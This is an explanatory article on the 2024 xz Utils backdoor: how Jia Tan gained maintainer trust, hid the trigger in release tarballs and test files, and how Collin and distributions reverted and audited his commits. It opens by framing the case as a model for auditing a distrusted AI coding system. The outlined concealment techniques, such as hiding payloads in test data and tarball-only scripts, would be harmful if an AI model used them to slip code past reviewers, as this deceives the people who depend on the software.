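# The response to the xz Utils backdoor as a model for auditing a trusted contributor's work

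## What happened to XZ Utils, and what had Jia Tan contributed?

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for lossless data compression on Linux and other Unix-like systems. It had two maintainers, who could accept changes and publish releases. In February and March 2024, one of them released two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way for its owner to run commands on other people's servers. He went by the name Jia Tan, but nobody has publicly established who he was or whether several people shared the account. Andres Freund disclosed the backdoor publicly on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a post to a security mailing list.

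Users could remove the backdoor by going back to an older version, but much of Tan's other work had already gone out in earlier releases. He had contributed for more than two years, and most of his work was useful. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, had to decide which parts to keep, and on what evidence. An organisation would face a similar task if it came to distrust an AI system that had been writing its code for a year.

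### How the code reaches users

Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, trace the project to 2005, when a small group that included Collin began it as LZMA Utils. Its method shrinks files to about 70% of the size that the older gzip program achieved, according to the programmer Russ Cox. His *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) is the fullest chronology of the years before the discovery. The tools that install software on Debian and Red Hat systems, dpkg and rpm, use XZ compression, and the Linux kernel uses it to unpack its own image at start-up. The compression code is in a library, liblzma, which other programs load to read or write compressed data. The project is still active and released version 5.8.3 on 31 March 2026 (XZ Utils, 2026).

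Code takes several steps to get from a developer to a user. Developers keep it in a repository, which holds the files and their full history. Each recorded change is a commit, with an author, a date and a message. New work goes into the main branch, called master, and developers copy fixes from there to stable branches for older versions. When a version is ready, a maintainer marks that point in the history with a tag, packs the files into an archive called a tarball, and signs it with a personal cryptographic key. A distribution is an operating system, such as Debian or Fedora, assembled from thousands of separately written programs. Its makers fetch the tarball from the original project (the "upstream") and build the packages that users install.

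The tarball need not match the repository. For every release, GitHub, which hosted the project, generates archives directly from the repository, and the XZ maintainers also uploaded four signed archives of their own. The uploaded archives legitimately contained files that the repository lacked, mostly build scripts generated by standard tools. A package maintainer who downloaded one therefore received some code that people reading the repository would not have seen.

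### From first patch to co-maintainer

Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and they look harmless even in hindsight. By 22 April 2022 Collin had accepted four of them. That day someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began to complain that another of Tan's patches was still waiting: "Patches spend years on this mailing list."

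A second stranger, Dennis Ens, wrote in May to ask whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for his slowness, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan might take a bigger role. Kumar complained again on 27 May, and more bluntly on 7 June: "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered the next day that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Both men kept pressing him, and Ens suggested that he hand over either the main version or the Java one. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

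Cox thinks the attacker probably invented Kumar and Ens, because the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. This evidence is good but circumstantial. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's commits, mailing list and GitHub records. They found other accounts with similarly narrow patterns of activity but no direct link between them.

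Tan's powers then grew by small steps:

- On 30 November 2022 Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with a shared one that reached both men.
- On 30 December Tan merged a batch of commits himself, so by then he could write to the repository.
- In March 2023 he became the contact for XZ Utils at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs automatically for errors.
- On 19 January 2024 he moved the project's website to GitHub.
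- On 20 March 2024, nine days before the disclosure, Collin proposed to list Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

Most of the work behind this rise was routine. Przymus and Durieux sorted the lines Tan had changed by type and found more documentation and translations than code. He mainly wrote code in 2022, but in 2023 he did most of the maintenance, including translations, the build system and automated tests, and announced releases and answered users' questions. Przymus and Durieux read the pattern as a low-effort way to gain credibility without close scrutiny, but they concede that it is hard to distinguish from the record of a keen and honest volunteer. Tan also sent patches to other projects.

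### The backdoor in outline

On 23 February 2024 Tan committed two binary files, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma, to the directory of test data. A compression project needs broken and odd files to test against. According to a note in the directory that predates Tan's arrival, many of the files were made by hand, so there was no better source than the files themselves. The directory was therefore a good hiding place, because a reviewer had nothing to compare its contents with. Freund remarked that version 5.6.0 did not even use the two files in a test. Collin corrected him in review notes later published on Tukaani, the project's website, explaining that the test script tries to decompress every file in the directory, including these two.

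The two test files did nothing harmful in the repository. Tan put the trigger, a modified copy of the build helper script build-to-host.m4, only into the tarballs of 5.6.0, released on 24 February, and 5.6.1, released on 9 March. When someone built the software from one of those tarballs, the modified script decoded another script from the first test file, and that script unpacked further instructions from the second. The instructions continued only on x86-64 Linux, with the GNU compiler and linker, and during the build of a Debian or RPM package. Freund supposed that the last condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. If all these conditions were met, the build process linked a ready-made piece of machine code into liblzma.

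The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora patch it so that it can report to systemd, the software that starts services on those systems, and the systemd library loads liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not apply the patch. Inside the SSH server, the backdoor replaced a function that helps check login keys with its own code. Anyone who held one particular private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

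The backdoor got its code in early enough by using "ifunc", a feature that lets a library choose among several versions of a function as a program starts. An account named Hans Jansen contributed ifunc support in June 2023, Collin reworked it, and Tan merged it. The account returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Przymus and Durieux still leave open whether the original patches were a genuine improvement, and Cox accepts that the change could have been innocent in itself.

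### How Freund found it

On 26 February, Debian added 5.6.0 to its unstable version, where developers try out new packages. The next day, Tan began writing to Fedora's packager to have it included there too. From 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for faulty memory access, reported errors on Red Hat's distributions. The backdoor caused these errors because it was written for a different memory layout.

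On 8 March, Tan committed a supposed fix that Cox calls a misdirection. He made the real repair a day later by replacing the two test files. In the commit message, he said that he had made the originals with random data and had now used a constant seed so that he could recreate the files. According to the 5.6.1 release notes of XZ Utils (2024), a bug had made liblzma "falsely report an invalid write to Valgrind".

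Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, was running Debian's unstable version. Over a few weeks, he noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time, and he also saw Valgrind errors. He timed a login attempt that was bound to fail, which took 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it. Most of the extra half-second came from the backdoor searching through tables of function names in memory. The delay disappeared when he first started the SSH server by hand, because the backdoor stayed inactive unless certain settings of a normal server start were present.

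Freund found the backdoor by investigating a performance problem and a memory error rather than by reading the source. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the fault upstream. On 28 March he warned Debian and a private list of distributors, and the next day, five weeks after the release of 5.6.0, he published his findings. He thought it more likely that Tan was involved than that an intruder had taken over Tan's computer, because Tan had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists.

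### Eight commits in about 690

The usual figure for the size of Tan's contribution comes from *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024). Colomar searched the log of all branches for commits with Jia Tan as author, and the dates in the result add up to 690 commits. A search for commits with Tan as committer gave 694. Git, the software that manages the repository, records both the author who wrote a change and the committer who put it into the repository, so the 694 include other people's work that Tan merged. Two days later, in *Re: Analysis on who is Jia Tan* (2024), Colomar traced four of the 694 to commits by Collin that Tan had re-applied, and withdrew a theory about Tan's whereabouts that he had based partly on their time zones.

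Both numbers count some changes twice, because a fix that went into master and then into a stable branch appears once for each. Colomar listed fourteen of the 690 commits by title and size, and these contain only ten different changes, four of which appear twice. The search also misses two commits that Cox found under variants of Tan's name. Some commits credited to one author also include another's work. In his notes on Tukaani, Collin describes a commit that Tan put in Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had done a large part of it, and two big changes to the decompression code that Collin edited slightly and committed in Tan's name. He saw no sign that anyone had forged a committer's name, but an auditor who searched for one author would have missed a little of that author's work and included a little of someone else's.

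Przymus and Durieux count eight commits that contained malicious code, all from 2024. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), his GitHub user name, says that purging the malicious files from the history of master would have meant dropping eight commits. Judging by the labels in his review notes, these eight don't include another harmful commit, which sabotaged the check for a security sandbox called Landlock.

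Eight in 690 is a little over 1%. The true share is somewhat higher, because the 690 include copies and the eight apparently do not, but it is still very small. Neither figure includes the trigger, which Tan never committed to the repository, so a reviewer could have read every line there without seeing it.

Tan's legitimate and malicious work overlapped. Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024. Tan published version 5.4.6 on 26 January, according to the release notes (XZ Utils, 2024), and Collin later found nothing malicious in it.

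### What Tan controlled and what he did not

Within forty minutes of Freund's post, Liguori (2024) advised readers in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* not to trust anything from the project's site, including older tarballs. He assumed that the attacker held the signing key and could alter past releases. If he had been right, every version the project had published would have been suspect.

Collin's statement describes much narrower access for Tan. Each maintainer signed with his own key, and Collin says he made every tarball that carries his signature. Cox lists 5.4.2 as the first release Tan built, but according to Collin's notes, Tan signed only the tag for that version.

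| Item | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Main website tukaani.org and the repositories at git.tukaani.org | Collin alone |
| Repositories and other material on GitHub | Tan had access, as did Collin |
| xz.tukaani.org, the project's home page from January 2024 | Tan had access to the pages, on GitHub; the address itself belonged to Collin's domain |
| Shared project email address | Forwarded to both men until 30 March 2024 |
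| Tarballs of 5.2.12, 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Tan made and signed them |
| Tarballs of 5.2.11 and 5.4.2 | Collin made and signed them; Tan signed the tags in the repository |

Accounts of Tan's role in the project's GitHub organisation differ. Cox says he joined it in October 2022, while Przymus and Durieux say he created it that December, which would have made him its owner. In either case, Collin treats everything on GitHub as accessible to Tan.

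These limits determined what Collin had to audit. He had to examine the commits, because Tan's changes had also gone into releases that Collin built. He also had to examine the two backdoored tarballs themselves, along with five earlier ones. He could skip older tarballs because Tan could not have forged Collin's signature on an altered one.

The description of who had which access comes from Collin himself. On 29 March, few people could have been sure he was trustworthy, and GitHub suspended his account along with Tan's. Outsiders can check parts of this description. The signatures on the tarballs show which key signed each one. Collin also reports that he detected no force pushes, which overwrite published history, on the master or stable branches after the move to GitHub. Przymus and Durieux examined the repository and GitHub's event records and also conclude that Tan did not rewrite the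 project's history this way.

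## What was cut off and reverted first, and how far back?

Debian replaced the backdoored package a day before the backdoor became public. Freund had privately warned Debian and other distributors, but not the XZ maintainers, because one of them seemed to be involved. One distributor informed CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

According to Debian's changelog, Sebastian Andrzej Siewior prepared Debian's package of version 5.6.1 at 22:53 on 27 March. Seventeen hours later, Salvatore Bonaccorso of the security team prepared a replacement built from the older 5.4.5. He marked it as critical but gave no reason. In Gentoo's public bug report, *=app-arch/xz-utils-5.6.0, =app-arch/xz-utils-5.6.1*, James (2024) quotes the notice he wrote that evening, in which he advised users to downgrade because of "a serious bug" under investigation.

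Anyone watching the packages, including Tan, could have seen these quiet reverts. At 09:02 UTC on 29 March, about seven hours before Freund's public post, Nader (2024) noted in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* that Debian had gone back to 5.4.5 while Ubuntu was still on 5.6.0. Nader was handling a request from a self-described upstream maintainer to bring 5.6.1 into Ubuntu, and nothing in the message suggests that Nader knew why Debian had reverted.

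Some readers of the mailing list thought the secrecy was a mistake. One proposed making any suspected active attack public at once, even without a fix. Marc Deslauriers objected that nobody had reason to believe the backdoor was being used. Tavis Ormandy replied, in the thread under Freund's post, that there was no reason to believe it was unused either. The secrecy lasted about a day, and Debian, SUSE, Fedora and Gentoo used that time to withdraw the package.

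### A package with two version numbers

Bonaccorso called the emergency package 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1. A Debian machine normally installs an update only if its version number is higher than the installed one, so machines with 5.6.1 would have skipped a package labelled 5.4.5 and kept the backdoor. The new label started with 5.6.1, so it ranked as an upgrade, and the rest of it showed that the code was really 5.4.5. At least one reader of Gentoo's bug report saw "5.6.1" on Debian's website and at first missed the rest of the label.

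The public advisory came out on 29 March. Bonaccorso (2024), in *DSA 5649-1 xz-utils security update*, wrote that the compromised packages had reached Debian's testing, unstable and experimental versions, but that no stable version was known to be affected. His list of affected packages began with 5.5.1alpha, a test version that Debian had received on 1 February, three weeks before Tan committed the two malicious test files. The list therefore covered more than the two releases Freund had named.

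Nobody knew yet how much else was wrong. Freund had worked out much of the backdoor by watching it run, but said he had not analysed all of it. In a reply archived by Openwall (2024), he wrote that people who built xz themselves were probably unaffected, but that he would still downgrade. Hans de Graaff of Gentoo's security team thought the likely effect on Gentoo was small, which would have meant a severity of about A4, but he entered A0 to allow for the worst case. Suspicion also fell on Collin. In a thread started that day by Jonathan Corbet, an editor of the Linux news site LWN, one participant noted that Collin's last patch in the main kernel dated from October 2021 and wondered why he had returned now. Another had spent the afternoon removing liblzma from as much of a distribution as possible, because there was "no more trust".

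### Closing the accounts

Collin (Larhzu on GitHub) could cut off only what he controlled. On 30 March he stopped the shared project address from forwarding mail to Tan. He also deleted the name xz.tukaani.org, which he says in his statement on the backdoor he will not bring back, and moved the projects to their old addresses on tukaani.org. Tan had no access to the main website or Collin's own server, so Collin had nothing to revoke there.

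Distributions also had to stop trusting Tan's signing key. Gentoo keeps copies of maintainers' public keys, including Tan's, so that its tools can check who signed a release. James blocked Tan's key on 30 March. He noted that this changed almost nothing, since he had already blocked every package that relied on it. Two months later he replaced Gentoo's copy of Collin's key with a renewed one that no longer carried Tan's signature (developers sign each other's keys to vouch that they belong to the right person). Gentoo deleted Tan's key on 29 June.

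GitHub acted more broadly, suspending both maintainers and disabling the whole repository. A Gentoo user reported the repository gone at 01:29 UTC on 30 March, within about ten hours of Freund's post. There was a case for disabling and suspending so widely, since anyone could download the backdoored tarballs from GitHub and no outsider could yet tell whether Collin was a victim or an accomplice.

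But the suspension also hampered people trying to find out what else Tan had done. The links to five commits in Freund's report stopped working. Phoronix's *GitHub Disables The XZ Repository Following Today's Malicious Disclosure* noted the same day that other suspicious changes had become harder to trace without the merge requests. Copies of a Git repository do not include these requests, which hold the discussion around proposed changes. On a mailing list for Cygwin, which brings Unix tools to Windows, Achim Gratz wanted to check version 5.4.6 but could not (Thompson, 2024).

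Even people who wanted a version from before Tan's time had trouble getting a copy they could trust. Python bundled one such version, 5.2.5, and a participant in the forum discussion *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor* found that both the project's GitHub page and xz.tukaani.org were offline. An old address on tukaani.org still led to a copy on SourceForge. The participant asked whether that copy was safe, since GitHub had apparently suspended the owner of tukaani.org, the other maintainer, as well as Tan.

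Copies of the repository kept the audit going. Everyone who downloads a Git repository gets its full history, and Collin's own server stayed up. Alexander Patrakov suggested a public mirror to replace the dead links. In the thread under Freund's post, Axel Beckert added that the mirror copied Collin's repository, not the GitHub one that Tan could write to. An auditor would want to know this because the two might not have matched. Another message in Openwall's archive describes a partial test. Its writer pointed a package's build recipe at the mirror instead of GitHub, and the source for 5.6.1 still matched the recipe's stored checksums. On 30 March, about eleven hours after the report that the GitHub repository was gone, Collin committed a fix for the sandbox check that Tan had sabotaged.

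GitHub restored Collin's account on 2 April and made the repositories available again on 9 April, ten days after disabling them. By then, some of the record was wrong. On 5 April GitHub had closed all the open merge requests and marked them as closed by Collin, who says he closed none that day. When he tried to reopen them on 12 April, GitHub closed them again under his name. In the separate Java version of the project, Collin had meanwhile added work to a copy on his own server that lacked Tan's two latest commits. To make the two copies match, he overwrote the history on GitHub, which deleted those commits. He describes them as harmless, but anyone checking the Java project later has to rely on his description or find an older copy.

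GitHub can also make a repository read-only. If it had done that and taken down the two bad releases, Tan could not have changed anything, and auditors could still have read the commits and discussions. The work survived the suspension mostly because Collin had kept his own server when the project moved to GitHub.

### Which version could anyone still trust?

Debian chose 5.4.5 because it didn't contain the known backdoor, but Tan had made and signed that tarball himself, so the revert replaced one of his releases with another. In a chat preserved in Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, Bonaccorso called the revert a "stop-gap measure". He explained that the team knew which versions activated the backdoor, but not everything the backdoor did or whether Tan had prepared other ways in before those versions.

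Others took the stop-gap as a judgement that the older version was safe. On the day of the disclosure, an Arch Linux user proposed in Arch Linux's *Backdoor found in xz 5.6.1* to return to the "last known good release", which the user identified as 5.4.5, "judging by debian". Gratz saw 5.4.6 being treated the same way and warned that it too dated from Tan's time as co-maintainer.

The most far-reaching proposal to Debian came in the opening message of bug 1068024, which James's bug report quotes. The message's author counted at least 750 commits or contributions by Tan, somewhat more than the search of the log gave, and noted that 5.4.5 still contained most of them. Some showed that Tan had studied the program's security closely. He could have added a memory error that let a specially prepared .xz file run commands on any machine that opened it. Such a flaw would be harder to notice than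 the known backdoor and would work against any program that reads these files. The author concluded that the risk of missing a subtle change outweighs the value of almost any single commit by a known attacker, and proposed that Debian return to 5.3.1, from before Tan's involvement, or vet his early commits and settle on a somewhat later point.

James answered that 5.3.1 was unsuitable. XZ Utils uses even middle numbers for stable releases and odd ones for development releases, so a distribution that wanted to go back that far would need a version from the 5.2 series. According to Julia Discourse's *PSA*, a notice for users of the Julia programming language, 5.2.5 has none of Tan's commits and 5.2.6 is the first version with any.

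Gentoo settled on 5.4.2, the last release with Collin's signature. A user had urged James to go back to it, asking how anyone who distrusted Tan could trust what Tan had signed. James restored 5.4.2 on the evening of 29 March "out of an abundance of caution", though he wrote that he knew of no specific problem that required it. Another user then objected that Tan's name was on the tag for that version. James replied that Gentoo's build recipe could check the archive itself against Collin's key. The archive's checksum also matched the one Gentoo had recorded when it first carried the release, so nobody had swapped the file since.

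This was good evidence of who had packed the archive but weaker evidence of what it contained, because Tan had been contributing for well over a year by then and his changes were in the code that Collin packed. A user raised this problem, and James agreed that it was "the big challenge". Version 5.4.1, which Debian considered because its stable edition already used it, had the same weakness. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates that version to January 2023, after Tan had begun merging commits himself.

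Alpine Linux changed the least. According to a comment in Gentoo's bug report, it kept version 5.6.1 but built it from the repository's files instead of Tan's tarball. That removed the trigger but kept everything Tan had put into the repository, including the sabotaged sandbox check, which Openwall's archive shows was in 5.6.1.

| Version | Tan's part in it | Who chose or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
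| 5.2.5 | None | Python already bundled it |
| 5.3.1 | None, but a development release | Author of Debian bug 1068024 |
| 5.4.1 | Commits | Considered by Debian, whose stable edition had it |
| 5.4.2 | Commits and the signature on the tag; Collin signed the tarball | Gentoo |
| 5.4.5 | Commits, and he made and signed the tarball | Debian, later FreeBSD |
| 5.6.1, built from the repository | Commits, including the malicious files but not the trigger | Alpine |

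Julia's developers would withdraw the older versions too, but only if evidence of flaws appeared. At the other extreme, someone on a Gentoo mailing list refused to use xz for anything. Schwartz (2024) replied that it was enough to return to a version from before the pressure campaign that had made Tan a maintainer.

### What a longer step back would have broken

Going back to an old version removes everyone's later work along with the suspect's. The 5.4 series added decompression in several threads. In October 2022 Guillem Jover tested a patch that let dpkg, the tool that installs Debian's packages, use the new function. Debian's *dpkg with threaded xz decompression* (2022) shows him running it that December and asking for the 5.4 library to reach more users, "the sooner the better". Debian put the library into its unstable version on 15 December. To return to 5.2 or 5.3.1 later, Debian would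 first have had to rebuild dpkg without the new function, or risk disabling the program it needed to deliver the downgrade.

Gentoo had the same worry about other packages. A program that uses a shared library records which functions it needs and, in many cases, the library version that introduced them. If the installed library is too old to include those functions, the program may not start. By the evening of 29 March, James had made only a first check of the differences between 5.4 and 5.6, and he said that going from 5.4 down to 5.2 was harder. This was one reason he hesitated before going back to 5.4.2.

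FreeBSD had a smaller version of this problem, although it had not been at risk. It had imported 5.6.0 but stripped out the test files and build scripts that the backdoor needed. Xin Li still went back to 5.4.5 on 5 April. In his commit message, reproduced in a FreeBSD forum thread about Freund's discovery, he said he did this to avoid confusion and to stop false alarms from security scanners that look only at the version number. FreeBSD then had to make an internal function of 5.4.5 public in a second change, because programs built against 5.6.0 needed it.

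Old versions also lack security fixes. Bug report 1068024 acknowledged that Debian would have to reapply one for xzgrep, which searches compressed files and had mishandled maliciously chosen file names. Debian had already added that fix to its package of 5.2.5 in April 2022, so its archive held a patched copy of a version released before Tan's first commit. Losing the fix was therefore a weaker objection to reverting than the programs it would break.

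Code from before Tan had faults too. In March 2026, XZ Utils fixed a memory error that affects every version since 5.0.0, although the project considers it unlikely that any application triggers it. The newer threaded decompression code, which dpkg had waited for, released memory too early, and Debian shipped the repair in April 2025. A return to 5.2.5 would have avoided that error, for reasons unrelated to Tan.

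A project can remove all of an author's work or only the parts that reviewers find to be bad. Total removal is quick to specify because nobody has to judge individual changes, and it also covers flaws that no reviewer would have spotted. But other people's code usually depends on the work by then, so removing it breaks things that someone has to fix under pressure. Selective removal keeps everything running but leaves in place whatever the reviewers miss. Linux kernel developers faced this choice in 2021 over patches from the University of Minnesota.

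For xz, the distributions mostly reverted by version, which is cruder than either. This removed honest work from after the chosen date and kept Tan's work from before it. But it was fast enough that Debian had its emergency package ready within a day, which left time for a review. Collin later found nothing wrong with how changes had been copied from the main branch to the stable ones, according to his review notes on Tukaani. Apart from translations, the stable branches were therefore exactly as sound as the main branch. If his review of the main branch missed nothing, and Tan's older tarballs held nothing extra, Gentoo's further step back guarded only against problems that did not exist, though nobody could have known that on 29 March.

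### Why the malicious commits stayed in the history

Collin planned a clean release from the start. By the afternoon of 30 March, he had said in a chat that he would probably release version 5.6.2, according to a reply in the thread under Freund's post. Before that, he wanted a repository whose contents he could fully approve, so he had to decide what to do with the harmful commits already in it.

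Collin could have rewritten the history of the main branch to remove the eight commits that touched the malicious files. He thought the main benefit would be that antivirus programs would stop flagging the files. But the files could do nothing without the trigger from the tarballs. The matter was still open around 11 April, with opinion leaning against a rewrite, according to a copy of his statement on a RIPE (2024) mailing list. He then decided to leave the history alone.

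There were other reasons for leaving the Git history intact, though Collin did not give them in his statement. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the previous commit's identifier, so changing one commit changes the identifier of every later one. Freund's links and any reviewer's notes would have pointed to commits no longer in the official history, and everyone with a copy would have had to reconcile it with the new version. To an outsider, a rewrite would also have looked much like an attempt to hide something, while some people still doubted Collin. Later investigators would have had to look elsewhere for the evidence.

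The files could be removed without losing the history, because a new commit can delete a file from the current version while the old commits still show what it contained. Similarly, on 30 March James added a step to Gentoo's package that builds directly from the latest repository, to delete the known bad test files before each build. He knew of nothing in the repository that could use them, but saw no reason to keep dangerous files around.

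### The return to 5.6.2

On 29 May 2024 Collin published clean releases and version 1.0 of his review notes. He and others had discussed dropping the 5.6 numbers and going straight to 5.8.0, but he thought it clearer to present 5.6.2 as a clean-up of what had gone wrong. He hoped 5.8.0 would soon replace the tainted 5.6 series. Debian packaged 5.8.0 in March 2025.

James had worked with Collin on the May releases and had rebuilt the tarball himself, finding only minor differences in dates. He added 5.6.2 and 5.4.7, a clean release in the older series, to Gentoo the same day. He also removed 5.4.6, which Gentoo had kept but blocked. He wrote that there was still no evidence against it, but no value in keeping it once a replacement existed.

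Debian waited a little longer. Siewior packaged 5.6.2 on 15 June, and Debian's package tracker shows it reaching the testing version on 23 June. The stop-gap had lasted eleven weeks, and its odd version number caused one last problem. A program that needed functions introduced in 5.6.0 might require that version or later. The emergency package met that requirement by its version number, but the 5.4.5 code inside it lacked the functions. On 3 July Siewior raised the requirement to 5.6.2 "due to the revert".

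## How were his commits reviewed, and what did the review find?

Collin was auditing Tan's commits by 30 March 2024, the day after the disclosure. He published a first draft of his review notes on 15 April and version 1.0 on 29 May, along with the clean releases (Larhzu, 2024, *xz backdoor*, his statement on tukaani.org). In the notes he gives a verdict on each commit or group of commits, and most of the verdicts are "OK". He identified nine harmful commits, corrected some ordinary mistakes and kept most of the rest.

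### What the notes cover

The notes, posted on Tukaani, run month by month from December 2022 to March 2024. Collin sorted the commits by the date they entered the repository, which can be much later than the date they were written. He doesn't explain why he started in December 2022, but that was when Tan first merged a batch of commits himself. Until then Collin had to add Tan's patches to the repository, so he had presumably read them once, when he had no reason to suspect Tan.

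That earlier work was not negligible, because Tan concentrated on code in 2022. Colomar listed fourteen commits by title and size. Ten of them are dated June to November 2022, before the period of the notes, and one of those ten added 441 lines to a test program.

Within the period, Collin left out trivial commits, such as additions to the list of people to thank and corrections of typos in comments. A commit's title does not reliably show whether the commit is trivial. Tan titled one of the backdoor commits "Fix typos in crc32_fast.c and crc64_fast.c", though Collin recognised it as part of the backdoor.

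He also never reviewed the .github directory, which holds the instructions that GitHub's servers follow to build and test each change, and the forms for reporting bugs. A bad file there would be more likely to weaken the project's tests than to reach users. Sam James of Gentoo later added licence labels to the directory's files for the automatic tests and remarked that he had checked each one and found it straightforward, according to a mirrored log of the commits leading to version 5.6.2 (Collin, 2024).

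Collin checked translations separately by comparing whole files with those of the Translation Project, the volunteer service from which XZ Utils takes them, which requires no knowledge of the languages. He could account for the differences he found. Many were spacing changes to fix the alignment of on-screen text. Translators had approved some of these by email without uploading a new file, and Collin and Tan had made others because they could not reach the translator.

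For everything else, he considered it enough to read the master branch, because he had found the copies of its commits in the 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 branches to be in order. Any flaw in a stable branch would therefore also be on master. In several places, a series of commits on master became a single commit in 5.4, which only has to have the same combined effect.

### How Collin read the commits

Collin reviewed related commits together, because many of the 690 commits corrected or replaced each other and reading them one by one would have wasted effort. In November 2023, for example, Tan needed several attempts to fix how xz checks file-name suffixes, and Collin advises anyone repeating the review to read those commits together.

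Where later work had rewritten the code, he reviewed the final version. For example, the code that calculates checksums on ARM64 processors was revised so many times in January 2024 that he looked only at the result. In other entries he notes that the code no longer exists. Reviewing this way is sensible if the aim is to make the next release safe, but it gives less assurance about older releases, which may still contain the intermediate versions. It would also miss a flaw that Tan had introduced and then quietly removed.

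For bulk edits, Collin used mechanical comparisons and published the commands. One commit was supposed only to reorder lines. Git displays such a change as removed lines, which start with a minus sign, and added lines, which start with a plus sign. Collin's command turns the minus signs into plus signs, sorts the lines and prints only those that occur once. A line that merely moved occurs twice and isn't printed, whereas a line that Tan also altered would be. The command doesn't show whether the new order is harmless, and it would also hide a new line that someone had inserted twice.

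He used a variant for a series of commits from September 2023 that changed the style of quotation marks throughout the project. The variant makes the same replacement in the old lines, then looks for lines that still differ. Collin had already verified this series when Tan made it.

Collin could compare other changes with an original. A file that Tan had taken from Gnulib, a GNU collection of reusable source code, matched the published version. Collin had written almost all of a new filter for RISC-V processors himself, so he had a copy outside the repository, and the committed code matched it. He also confirmed that Tan had correctly merged changes that other people had proposed on GitHub. These comparisons are strong evidence that Tan slipped nothing in while copying.

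In some entries, Collin relies on memory, accepting a commit because he had discussed it with Tan or because it matches what several people had decided. Only the people in those conversations can repeat that check.

### Sound work and ordinary mistakes

Collin does not total his verdicts, and one entry may cover a single commit or a long series, so the number of commits in most classes can only be estimated. By a rough count, fifteen to twenty entries describe a mistake by Tan, and about a dozen describe an approach Collin disliked. Only the harmful commits have an exact count, which is nine.

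The sound work included large improvements to the documentation, new tests, and options that let users combine compression filters in more ways. In August 2023 Tan added a missing check for integer overflow in the index, the part of an .xz file that records where its blocks are. Collin and others concluded that in practice the overflow could only trigger an internal check that production builds seldom enable, but the fix was still worth having. Another of Tan's commits fixed a very old bug in the Windows version. Tan sometimes exaggerated. In December 2023, for example, he overstated the seriousness of two missing initial values, which could cause a problem only if a program called a function in a way that no program had reason to.

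The mistakes look like those of any busy programmer:

| Month of commit | Mistake | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | A test program leaked memory | Collin fixed it a few days later |
| January 2023 | A tidied-up check of file-name suffixes introduced a regression | Collin noticed in November 2023, and the first repair was wrong too |
| April 2023 | A copy-and-paste error broke the detection of the Clang compiler | A later commit fixed it |
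| May 2023 | Tan changed two comparisons of integer sizes wrongly | Tan reverted it, because Collin's objection had come slightly too late to stop it |
| July 2023 | A comparison with the memory limit used "less than" instead of "at most" | It made no practical difference, and Collin rewrote the code in May 2024 |
| January 2024 | A mistyped name left an unneeded table in the ARM64 checksum code | Collin fixed it before the May 2024 release |
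| January 2024 | The FreeBSD part of the same code did not check for errors | Collin fixed it before the May 2024 release |

None of these would have been much use to an attacker. Several were in tests or compiler detection, and Collin had caught some of them within days, long before he suspected Tan. The suffix regression is less comforting, because it survived for ten months in a project with two attentive maintainers.

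The review also improved code that wasn't under suspicion. While reading one of Tan's tests, Collin found a bug in the function it tested, which sometimes failed to report the position of an error, contrary to its documentation. He marked many of his fixes with the identifier of the commit they corrected. In the 5.6.2 log, at least six of his commits refer to the same commit from July 2023, which had made the memory use calculation more complicated than necessary.

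### Code he disliked but kept

In several entries Collin accepts code that he would not have written. In March 2023 Tan added some definitions to the library's public interface that Collin considered useless and still does. Tan "kept insisting on them", and Collin gave in because nothing was technically wrong. Tan also wanted his tests to use the library's internal header files, and Collin eventually agreed. He found Tan's solution for installing shortcuts on Windows well researched but too complex, and simplified it later.

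Collin did not hold this persistence against the code. In his entries, he judged whether a change was harmful separately from whether it was good, so he could admit that a change was clumsy without having to remove it. The elaborate code he disliked did take longer to check. He rewrote some of it in May 2024, which left him less of Tan's work to vouch for.

### Nine harmful commits

On 9 April 2024 Collin removed the backdoor's files from the 5.6 branch with one commit that undid eight of Tan's. His commit message lists all eight. The list does not include the sabotage of the Landlock sandbox, which brings the total to nine commits.

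| Date in 2024 | Title of Tan's commit | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January | Add two RISC-V Filter test files | Test data for a new feature |
| January | Use smaller dictionary size in RISC-V test files | A detail that Collin had mentioned |
| 23 February | Add a few test files | More test data |
| 26 February | Fix Linux Landlock feature test in Autotools and CMake builds | A stricter test for a sandbox |
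| 8 March | Fix false Valgrind error report with GCC | A workaround for a compiler quirk |
| 9 March | Fix typos in crc32_fast.c and crc64_fast.c | Tidying |
| 9 March | Update RISC-V test files | Better coverage by tests |
| 9 March | Test --single-stream can decompress bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz | A use for one of the odd files |
| 9 March | Update two test files | Test data that others could recreate |

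Tan used legitimate work as cover for the backdoor. The RISC-V filter was largely Collin's code, and it needed test files. When Collin mentioned the dictionary size, a compression setting, he unintentionally gave Tan what he calls in his notes a good excuse to update something in the backdoor. The RISC-V files contained genuine tests, though these would have fitted into much smaller files.

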